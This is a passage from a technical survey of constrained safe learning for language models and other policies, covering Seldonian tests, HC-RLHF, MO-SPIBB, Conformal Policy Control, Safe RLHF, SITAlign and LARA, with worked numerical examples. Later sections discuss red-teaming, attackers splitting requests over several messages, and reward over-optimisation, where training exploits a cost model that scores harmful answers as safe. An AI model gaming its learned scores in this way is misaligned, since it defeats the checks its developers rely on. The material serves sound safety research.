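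Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the difference between men's and women's prediction errors within the limit, with a guarantee at approximately 95% confidence.

A second experiment used the same records to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials and δ = 0.05. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, and they lost little accuracy. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods designed for fair classification, each violated at least one. With small datasets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution, while the other methods always returned one.

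All five definitions compare men and women as whole groups, so, like other limits on averages, they leave smaller groups within each unprotected.

The insulin study is closer to policy selection. A person with type 1 diabetes uses a rule to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the algorithm searches for a better rule using daily records collected under the old one. The constraint is that the new rule must not lead to more low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The study ran 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism instead of on patients.

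Both algorithms in the comparison use importance sampling to estimate how a new rule would perform. They give more weight to recorded days whose doses the new rule would have been more likely to choose. The standard algorithm then returns the rule with the highest estimate. The rules it returned often increased low blood sugar, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours rules whose estimates are too high, and a penalty in the reward does not correct that.

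The Seldonian algorithm never increased low blood sugar in any trial, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. Zero violations in 200 independent trials is strong evidence, since it puts the true violation rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But all the trials used a simulator. The guarantee is also approximate, because the supplementary material describes the algorithm as quasi-Seldonian. The researchers present both studies as proof of principle and warn against using the learned rules directly in clinical practice.

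### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF by testing the trained model on separate prompts before returning it. HC-RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and the average cost must not exceed a ceiling c.

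During training, HC-RLHF enforces a stricter constraint than the one it will test:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ c.

The number K allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It is

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number in the safety test, and t_B and t_n are values from Student's t-distribution. At δ = 0.1 both are close to 1.3. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. They enforce the constraint with a multiplier.

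This padding can be large. With batches of 64, a safety test of 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 10 (all chosen for illustration), K is about 0.69 and the average cost must be almost 7 below the ceiling. Nearly all of the padding comes from the batch term, so collecting more test data would hardly reduce it.

The safety test then computes the average cost on the held-out prompts and adds t_n × standard deviation/√n. With the same figures, the addition is only 0.2. If the result is at or below the ceiling c, HC-RLHF returns the model, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". The printed algorithm compares the result with zero instead of c, which is correct only when c = 0.

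The guarantee comes entirely from this test. The strict training constraint makes the model more likely to pass, but the proof does not use it. A developer who trained with Safe RLHF or any other method and then applied the same test once would have the same guarantee.

HC-RLHF was run 30 times on the open model Qwen2-1.5B to measure how often it returns an infeasible model. Each run used 1,000 resampled training prompts, a ceiling of zero and δ = 0.1. No failures appeared when every result was checked on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 30 independent successes would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% at p ≈ 9.5%. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson method. The experiment therefore supports a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, though 28 trials without a failure would not have been enough. The trials drew on the same pool of prompts,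 so they were not fully independent.

All 30 candidates passed the safety test. The experiment shows that the strict training constraint produced feasible models, but it gives little evidence of how well the test rejects infeasible ones. A better trial of the test would use models whose true cost is slightly above the ceiling and count how many pass.

Another experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples, 4,000 more for the safety test, and five different ceilings.

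| Ceiling on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran one trial at each ceiling, which they acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate for Safe RLHF. Much of the difference may come from the padding, which a developer could also add to Safe RLHF by making it aim well below the ceiling she needs.

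The stricter constraint did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two Llama models on 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55, Safe RLHF more helpful on 30 and neither on 15. For harmlessness, the figures were 46, 29 and 25. The helpfulness gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the harmlessness gap is borderline for a sample of this size.

### What the language-model guarantee assumes

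HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation for large samples unless the costs include rare, extreme values. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 1,100. The true average is about 0.1, just above a ceiling of zero. If a test on 1,000 answers contains no extreme answer, the observed average is −1 with no variation, and the model passes. This has a 37% chance of happening, even if the test's nominal δ is 0.1, so the test would accept this infeasible model more than a third of the time.

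Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem if the developer knows the lowest and highest possible costs. Its margin is proportional to the difference between these two values. For costs between −30 and 30, 4,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 1.0, five times the t-test's margin when the costs have a standard deviation of 10. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues give a version of their test based on this inequality.

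The theorem also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe answers to half of medicine questions and 2% of other questions. If a tenth of the questions are about medicines, S is 93.2. If that share rises to a fifth, S falls to 88.4, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The researchers mention that users may also rephrase requests to evade detection. Testing on a sample of ordinary prompts cannot measure how the assistant will respond to people trying to make it fail.

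Finally, the theorem covers harm only as the cost model scores it. HC-RLHF trains this model to predict which of two answers people judged more harmful, using the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the answers' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those judgements equally well, but it could make a feasible policy infeasible. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the cost of harmful answers up and that of harmless ones down, which makes zero the boundary between them. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its training data do not determine where that boundary should be. The confidence parameter δ does not account for this uncertainty.

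### Improving on an existing policy from its records

A developer may have no meaningful minimum level but already have a policy in use. She can then require the new policy to do at least as well as the old one on every objective. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, study this problem for a learner that cannot try anything new and has only records of what the old policy did. The user assigns weights to the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum among policies that satisfy

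Pr( on every objective, new value − old value > −ζ ) > 1 − δ,

where ζ is a small tolerance. Unlike the Seldonian probability, this one takes the records as given and treats the environment as uncertain.

The method, MO-SPIBB, keeps the new policy close to the old one where data is scarce. It assigns each action in each state an error e, which is large if the old policy rarely took that action there. In every state, the sum over actions of e × |change in the action's probability| must be at most ε.

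Suppose ε is 0.1, two common actions have e = 0.02, and a rare action has e = 0.5. Moving all the probability from one common action to the other uses 0.04 of the 0.1 allowance. Moving probability q from a common action to the rare one uses 0.52q, so q can be at most 0.19. The algorithm also requires that, in every state, the new choice of actions looks no worse than the old one on each objective. Without this rule, a gain on one objective could offset a loss on another in the weighted sum.

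In theory, the loss on any objective is at most ε v_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10v_max, although no loss can exceed 2v_max. For long tasks with γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.02.

The experiments are more encouraging. For each setting, Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, and gave the algorithms between 10 and 2,000 recorded episodes. Maximising the weighted sum alone often made the agent worse than the old policy on at least one objective, however much data it had. With well-chosen values of ε, MO-SPIBB kept the rate of such failures below the chosen δ of 10% and still improved on the old policy.

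They also applied it to hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, scored at the end of treatment as +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. The other was to avoid treatments that doctors had rarely used in similar patients.

| Policy | Estimated survival score | Estimated penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
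| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, weight on survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| MO-SPIBB, weight on survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| MO-SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

A survival score of 97.7 would mean almost every patient lived, which is hard to believe. The policy in that row relies heavily on rare treatments, for which the estimates are least reliable. In 722 of the model's 750 states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while MO-SPIBB with equal weights did so in 93. All the survival figures are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues stress that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

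A guarantee relative to an old policy requires only that the new policy do at least as well, so if the assistant now in use has S = 85, a new one with S = 85 meets the requirement even if 85 is too low. The paper explains how to add a fixed minimum level. If the old policy's value plus the estimated improvement, less an allowance for error, reaches the minimum, the algorithm can guarantee that minimum. Otherwise it returns no solution.

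### Regulating a policy that is already trained

Sometimes a developer has a safe policy π₀ and a newly trained policy π₁ that performs better but may break the ceiling. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine the two without retraining either. Their regulated policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min( π₁(action), β π₀(action) ).

The number β limits how many times more often the regulated policy can take an action than the safe one, before its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy gives risky answers 2% of the time and the new policy gives them 40% of the time. At β = 5, the two minimums are 0.1 for risky answers and 0.6 for the rest, so after rescaling the regulated policy gives risky answers one time in seven. At β = 20 it matches the new policy, and when β is very small it matches the safe one.

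The developer finds β using records of the safe policy's answers and whether each broke the constraint. She starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each step she reweights the records to estimate the regulated policy's expected loss, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss. She stops before the estimate first exceeds the ceiling c. The expected loss of the resulting policy is then at most

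c + max(c, B − c) × s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if a different case replaced one of the records. With c = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the bound is 0.118.

This is an average over possible sets of records as well as over answers. If half of all developers obtained policies with a 5% rate of unsafe answers and the other half obtained policies with a 15% rate, the average would be 10%, but half of the policies would break a 10% ceiling. A Seldonian test with δ = 0.05 would rule that out. However, it does not limit how far an infeasible policy that passes can exceed the ceiling.

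| Method | What it bounds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithms, including HC-RLHF | The chance of returning a policy that breaks a fixed limit | Data kept apart from training |
| Learn then Test | The chance that any accepted setting breaks a fixed limit | Data kept apart from training and a list of settings |
| MO-SPIBB | The chance of falling more than a tolerance below an existing policy on any objective | Records from that policy |
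| Conformal Policy Control | The expected loss, up to a term for instability | A safe policy, its records, and the probabilities both policies assign to actions |

The theorem for Conformal Policy Control assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the ceiling and that the developer can compute the weights exactly. In practice the researchers approximate the weights, because exact ones take too much computation. They also warn that the developer may have to recalibrate β if the mix of prompts changes.

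One experiment compares Learn then Test with a related method by Prinster and colleagues that, like Conformal Policy Control, bounds an expected loss. Both methods removed doubtful claims from medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a limit on the share of false claims among those that remained. At every limit, their method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more. Learn then Test removed more claims because it had to meet the limit with high probability, while the other method had to meet it only on average.

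The hardest test of Conformal Policy Control was a search for high-scoring sequences in an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences, learned from their scores and proposed more. Without a limit on invalid sequences, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules of the problem and were useless. With the limit set somewhat above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. This limit is much looser than anyone would accept for an assistant's unsafe answers, but an invalid sequence in this search uses up only one evaluation.

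## Language models trained under a safety constraint

A safety test can reject an unsafe model, but the developer still has to train one that passes. RePO and HC-RLHF both start from Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) present as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training from human feedback.

### How human judgements become scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each answer y a score R(y), so that σ(R(y1) − R(y2)) matches how often people prefer y1 to y2. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted share of people who prefer it is 88%. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference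 model.

In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall verdict on each pair of answers. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so each annotator has to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions made their judgements more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single verdict. They still disagreed about safety a third of the time, which limits how accurate any model trained on their judgements can be.

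The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the safety judgements train the cost model, C. The cost model treats each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between the two, which has a cost of zero. The predicted probability that an answer y is harmful is σ(C(y)), or 88% at a cost of 2, 50% at zero and 5% at −3. These probabilities are approximate because the safety rankings also influence the scores. Using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead improved harmlessness much less.

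### The constraint and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state the requirement for every answer, as C(y) ≤ 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] ≤ c.

The average is over prompts and the model's answers to them, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. The ceiling c was 0 in the first training round and −3 in the two later rounds.

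Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier. The language model generates answers, the two scoring models rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises. The multiplier then changes by

new λ = λ × exp(αλ(average cost − c)),

where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that handle images as well as text.

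This rule keeps λ above zero, unlike the additive update described earlier, which can set it to zero. But λ changes slowly when it is small. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 points above the ceiling, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.05, but from 0.1 to only about 0.1005. So if λ shrinks while the average cost stays below the ceiling for a long time, it will recover slowly when the model starts to break the constraint again.

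The penalty for moving away from the reference model also depends on λ. Dai and colleagues split it equally between the reward and the cost, so its coefficient relative to R − λC is β(1 + λ)/2. With their β of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 3. A constraint that is hard to meet raises λ and therefore also keeps the model closer to its reference.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

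The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that gave harmful answers to about half of their evaluation prompts. In each round they generated answers with the latest model, collected labels for them, trained new reward and cost models, and finally trained the language model. From the second round on, they also red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked.

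| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Pairs the cost model ranked correctly | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Answers it classified correctly as safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Classification accuracy fell by 11 percentage points between the first two rounds. A likely reason is that the first round had removed the most obviously harmful answers and red-teaming had added harder prompts, so the remaining cases were more difficult to judge.

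Human annotators judged 53.08% of answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. For a small model in 2023, this was strong evidence that training under a constraint could improve both.

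### Comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the fixed score R − νC, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Models with ν of 0.5 or less neglected harmlessness, and those with ν of 5 or more neglected helpfulness. Models with ν of 1 or 2 balanced the two better, but Safe RLHF still outperformed them.

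Multiplier theory does not predict that Safe RLHF should beat every fixed weight. Under a KL penalty, each λ has exactly one best policy, so if training had fully converged, a model trained with ν fixed at the final λ and the same penalty would have been identical to Safe RLHF's. Several practical differences could explain the result. The seven fixed weights leave wide gaps, such as the one between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference model also grows with λ, which does not happen with a fixed weight. Finally, real training stops before it converges, so the path λ takes can influence the final model.

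The comparison is therefore good evidence that an adjustable multiplier saves the developer from having to search for a fixed weight, but weak evidence that no fixed weight would work. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for the same kind of problem.

### Llama 2's cut-off for each answer

Meta used a simpler rule to train Llama 2, an open model it released in 2023. The reward for an answer was its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the answer's helpfulness score.

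Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1. An answer with 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness gets 0.7, and one with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.5. As with a minimum level, extra safety above the cut-off does not increase the reward on these prompts. On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score, so the same three answers get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.

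Llama 2's rule applies to each answer separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset an unsafe answer to another. But the rule does not adjust to how often the model fails. Safe RLHF keeps raising λ while the average cost is above the ceiling, whereas under Llama 2's rule a third of the answers could stay below the cut-off throughout training without training pushing any harder to fix them. Dai and colleagues group Llama 2 with methods that require someone to set the balance between helpfulness and harm by hand.

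### Applying the constraint when the model answers

Developers who train a model to meet a requirement must retrain it whenever the requirement changes. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, instead adjusts a finished model's token probabilities as the model writes. It samples ten candidates for the next token and estimates the scores each would lead to by having an existing model complete the answer. It then needs a multiplier for each minimum level. Computing these exactly for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates the dual function with a quadratic around zero and uses the multipliers that minimise the quadratic.

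In the main experiment, SITAlign maximised helpfulness subject to a minimum harmlessness score. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's on both measures, and the win-tie rate was the share of prompts on which the method's answer was at least as good. For helpfulness, SITAlign's win-tie rate was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which combines the objectives with fixed weights.

However, MOD had the higher win-tie rate for harmlessness, so the two methods were not compared at the same level of safety. MOD might have closed some of the gap with less weight on harmlessness. The requirement was also lenient. It was a win-tie rate of 50% for harmlessness, which corresponded to a score of about −12, so up to half of SITAlign's answers could be more harmful than the baseline's. The earlier finding that GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers above −12 harmless makes this less alarming,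 but it came from a different set of answers.

SITAlign's theorems bound the loss in the Lagrangian but do not directly bound the constraint violation. Extra helpfulness can offset a safety shortfall in the Lagrangian. For example, at λ = 4/3, assistant A of the four reaches the optimal Lagrangian value of 76.7 even though its safety score is 10 percentage points below the required minimum.

SITAlign's KL penalty rules out exact ties like this one, but not near-ties. With such a penalty and the right λ, a Lagrangian gap of G means that the policy's KL divergence from the best policy is G/β. Pinsker's inequality then limits the violation to the range of the scores times √(G/(2β)). The harmlessness scores in the calibration experiment spanned 36 points, so even G/β = 0.02 would allow a violation of up to 3.6 points.

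### LARA's experiments

Chittepu and colleagues use LARA to find λ without training the language model. In their experiments, they drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored all 40,000. They then resampled these prompts 10,000 times, calculated λ for each resample, and used the 97.5th percentile as a cautious estimate, which took about two minutes. For each new prompt, they generated 20 answers and kept the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called Best-of-N.

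The table shows results for Llama 3.2-3B at several ceilings.

| Ceiling on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | – | Infeasible |

LARA met every feasible ceiling, usually with a small margin, but the average cost changed by only about one point over the whole range of ceilings. The average was already −3.50 when Best-of-N ignored cost. Lowering the ceiling from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied λ by ten but reduced the average cost by only 0.14, because few of the 20 answers were much safer than the ones already chosen.

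Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is too loose to be useful at this scale. One of its terms contains the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest sizes of the reward and cost and Λ is the highest λ in the search. If R, C and β are all 1 and Λ is 2, this term is about 18,000 with 20 answers per prompt, while the error in average cost that it bounds cannot exceed 2. The results on separate test prompts are better evidence that the calibration works.

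The researchers also compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N with LARA's λ was the best of the methods that leave the model unchanged, and was about as good as SafeDPO, a training method that uses less compute than Safe RLHF. Methods that used λ to steer individual tokens did much worse on helpfulness, and reward and cost models scored all of them below the original model.

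The measured effect of λ depended on which models scored the answers. The reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF rated Best-of-N's answers as very harmful at λ = 0 and much safer at LARA's λ. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly differed between the two values.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to rate helpfulness and harmlessness as if they were one quality. Across all methods and settings, its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the released scoring models. If its ratings reflect overall quality, a gain in safety and a loss in helpfulness could cancel out. But we would also expect these results if selection had improved the cost scores without making the answers much safer. Human labels for a few hundred answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

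### A limit on the score is not a limit on harm

All these methods constrain a learned score. If the cost model scores some harmful answers as safe, training can lower the measured cost either by making answers safer or by producing more of those harmful answers. Over-optimisation occurs when improving a score further no longer improves what it is supposed to measure, or makes it worse.

Suppose half of a model's answers to hostile prompts are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 14% of answers, about the error rate in Safe RLHF's third round. Then 7% of all answers are harmful but scored as safe, and 43% are correctly scored as safe. If the developer picks at random among the answers scored as safe, 14% of the answers she picks will be harmful.

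Suppose she draws several answers to each prompt and keeps the most helpful one that the cost model scores as safe. On hostile prompts, harmful answers are often more helpful than harmless ones. If they always are, she keeps a harmful answer whenever the cost model scores at least one of the harmful answers she draws as safe.

| Answers drawn per prompt | Chance of keeping a harmful answer |
|---|---|
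| 5 | 30% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

In every row, the answers she keeps meet the ceiling according to the cost model. Reinforcement learning can search for such answers more thoroughly than drawing 100 samples, because it changes the model that generates them.

The example is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the reward model always scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones and that the cost model's errors are independent from one answer to the next. Safe RLHF's final model gave harmful answers only 2.45% of the time, so its training was far from this worst case.

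Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated over-optimisation of a single reward in 2022. They used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

A constraint might reduce this problem, because training stops lowering the cost score once the policy meets the ceiling. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves this question to future research. The example above suggests that the benefit is limited. The developer never tries to lower the cost below the ceiling, but her search for helpfulness still leads her to policies that the cost model scores incorrectly.

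### Which results had an independent judge

An evaluation can detect over-optimisation only if the judge does not make the same mistakes as the cost model. The main results differ greatly in how well they meet this condition.

| Result | Judge | Independent of the score that training or selection used? |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: fall in harmful answers to 2.45% | Human annotators | Yes |
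| Dai and colleagues: comparison with fixed weights | GPT-4 | Yes |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*: gain over MOD | GPT-4 | Yes, but GPT-4 also helped to set the threshold |
| Chittepu and colleagues: ceilings met | The cost model that selected the answers | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues: comparison of methods | Models released with Safe RLHF, and GPT-4o-mini | Partly for the released models, yes for GPT-4o-mini |
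| Li and colleagues: optimistic against ordinary updates | The reward and cost models used in training | No |

The released models count as only partly independent because their training labels came from the same annotation scheme as the labels used for LARA's own scoring models.

For the last row, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round and used the same two models to evaluate it. The result shows that optimistic updates optimised those scores better, but the experiment did not test whether the answers were safer. The comparison also used a step size of 0.5 for the multiplier, at least 12 times as large as any that Dai and colleagues used.

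*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the scores a fixed cost model assigned to Alpaca-7B's answers. Training under a cost constraint should lower such scores whether or not it reduces harm, so the later human labels are much stronger evidence.

The language models in all these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none was designed to reason at length before answering. In Safe RLHF, the cost model was the same size as the model it scored. A much more capable language model might be better at finding answers that its cost model misjudges, so these experiments could understate the problem.

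### Ways to limit over-optimisation

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels in each round, and Safe RLHF relies on this. If one round of training turns up harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, annotators can label them before the next round. But the cost model's accuracy did not improve over the three rounds, because each new model and each new set of attacks changed the answers it had to score. No later round can correct mistakes made in the final round, so the developer still needs an independent evaluation of the model she releases.

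An ensemble scores each answer with several cost models and uses the highest cost. If three models made independent errors, all three would accept a harmful answer only 0.14³ ≈ 0.3% of the time. In the example with 20 draws, the chance of keeping a harmful answer would fall from 77% to about 3%. But the ensemble would also reject 36% of safe answers.

Models trained on the same labels are also likely to share errors. If half the harmful answers that one model misses are missed by all three, the chance of keeping a harmful answer is still at least 51%. An ensemble therefore helps most when its members learn from different data or different annotators.

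The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far training can shift probability towards misjudged answers. If these make up 7% of the reference model's answers, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 could raise their share to at most 88%. Choosing the best of 20 answers produces a divergence of at most about 2. Keeping the maximum share of misjudged answers below 20% would require a divergence below about 0.09, which leaves little room to improve helpfulness.

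The limit is more useful when misjudged answers are rare, but it can still allow many of them. Even if they made up one in a million of the reference model's answers, a divergence of 2 could raise their share to as much as 18%, though ordinary training may stay far below that.

Liu and colleagues propose training without learned reward and cost models, whose weaknesses they say include misspecification, overfitting and sensitivity to changes in the data. Instead, at every update, people compare the current policy's outputs and judge whether individual outputs are harmless enough. This prevents the policy from exploiting a fixed cost model, but requires new human judgements throughout training. The convergence theorem assumes a known mathematical relationship between true harmlessness and people's judgements, and collecting more judgements will not reveal harms that people consistently overlook.

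### Changed and hostile prompts

As with a safety test, a model that meets the ceiling on the developer's prompts can exceed it on other people's. Chittepu and colleagues recognise this risk and present their cautious estimate of λ as a partial protection. Resampling the same 2,000 prompts shows how much λ varies by chance, but not how the model will respond to a type of prompt that they don't include.

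Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B, given earlier, suggest that the difference can be large. After Safe RLHF, about nine in ten answers met the ceiling, but when most of the prompts were hostile, GPT-4 judged only about half of the answers safe. Both the prompts and the judge changed, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from each.

Red-teaming lets the developer add hostile prompts to the training mix. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 technical report, and Anthropic also described using such prompts in RLHF. Training on these prompts teaches the model to handle known attacks, but it does not set a limit on the model's average cost. Dai and colleagues also kept 10% of their red-team prompts from each phase for evaluation, so the 2.45% figure covers some hostile prompts, but only ones written to attack earlier versions of the model.

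A real attacker can adapt to the released version and try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.45% chance of producing a harmful answer, 28 attempts would give an even chance of at least one harmful answer. Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, each of which looks harmless alone. Safe RLHF covered only single questions and answers. Dai and colleagues recommend adding separate checks before and after the model responds.

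## Choosing the minimum level, and what to do when no policy meets it

Every method so far starts from a minimum level that someone has already chosen. The developer required S ≥ 90, but the theory would have worked just as well if she had required 85 or 97.

### Finding the attainable range

She can start by finding out which minimum safety levels would make a difference. Maximising safety alone gives C, with S = 99, so no policy meets a level above 99. Maximising helpfulness alone gives A, with S = 80, so a level below 80 would not change which policy is chosen.

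If she wants to verify the level with a safety test, the top of the range is lower. With 1,000 test answers and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 3.9 points, so even a perfect score of 100 gives a lower bound of 96.1. She therefore could not use this test to verify that C meets a level of 97, even though it does.

For a trained network, the top of the range is only an estimate. A training run aimed at safety alone can show that a level is attainable, but if the run falls short of that level, a better one might still reach it. The safest policy may also be useless, because a model that refuses every question can score close to 100 on safety.

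### The price of each extra point

The developer needs to know how much helpfulness she would lose at each minimum level within the range. If she can mix versions, the best policies are as follows.

| Minimum level for S | Best policy | H | Cost in H of the next point of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | A | 90 | 1.33 |
| 85 | Two thirds A, one third B | 83.3 | 1.33 |
| 90 | One third A, two thirds B | 76.7 | 1.33 |
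| 95 | B | 70 | 7.5 |
| 97 | Half B, half C | 55 | 7.5 |
| 99 | C | 40 | No policy available |

When H is plotted against the minimum safety level, the steepness of the curve is the helpfulness lost for each extra point of safety. This loss rises more than fivefold at 95, which gives a developer a good reason not to go far beyond that level. Between 80 and 95 the loss is constant, so the slope gives no reason to stop at a particular level, and she has to decide whether a point of safety is worth 1.33 points of helpfulness.

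The multiplier at the optimum equals this price, as noted earlier, but only near the current level. At a level of 90 the right multiplier is λ* = 4/3, and no policy has a value of H + λ*(S − 90) above 76.7. Any policy with S of at least 91 gets at least λ* from the second term, so its H is at most 76.7 − λ*. In general, if P*(d) is the best primary value at level d, then for any other level d′

P*(d′) ≤ P*(d) − λ*(d′ − d).

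Raising the level by one point therefore lowers the best achievable H by at least λ*, and lowering the level by one point raises it by at most λ*. So forecasts of H based on the current multiplier are never too low, but they can be too high. Extrapolating from a level of 90 with a multiplier of 4/3 gives an H of 64.7 at a level of 99, where the true figure is 40. At a level of 70 it gives 103.3, although no policy has an H above 90.

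At exactly 95 the curve has a corner, and every multiplier between 4/3 and 7.5 is correct. An algorithm that stops at λ = 4 has found the right policy, but 4 is neither the gain from relaxing the level nor the loss from tightening it. If there is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the multiplier includes the change in that penalty as well as the lost helpfulness.

### Where a level can come from

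Sometimes an outside constraint sets the level. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a model for a phone or similar device, which cannot ship if it needs more memory than the device has. They add that such levels carry over to new architectures more easily than penalty coefficients do. If the developer replaced all four assistants, S ≥ 90 would still mean the same thing, whereas a weight of 4/3 means nothing without A and B. But a regulator may set a limit on injuries or complaints rather than on S, and the developer must then work out what value of S would satisfy it.

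She can also set the minimum level at the score of the system already in service. If that system scores 88, a level of 88 is certainly attainable, and if the evaluators are somewhat lenient, they are probably lenient towards both systems. But the new system may keep the old one's faults. Allowances for noise can also accumulate. If each release is allowed to score one point below the last, five releases can lower the level from 88 to 83.

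If neither source is available, people can read answers with a range of scores and decide the score below which they become unacceptable. SITAlign's cut-off of −12 was chosen this way, with GPT-4 in place of human readers.

### Stopping where a score stops tracking quality

Another way to choose a level is to find where over-optimisation begins. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set the level at the "proxy point", the value of a learned score beyond which further increases make the output worse.

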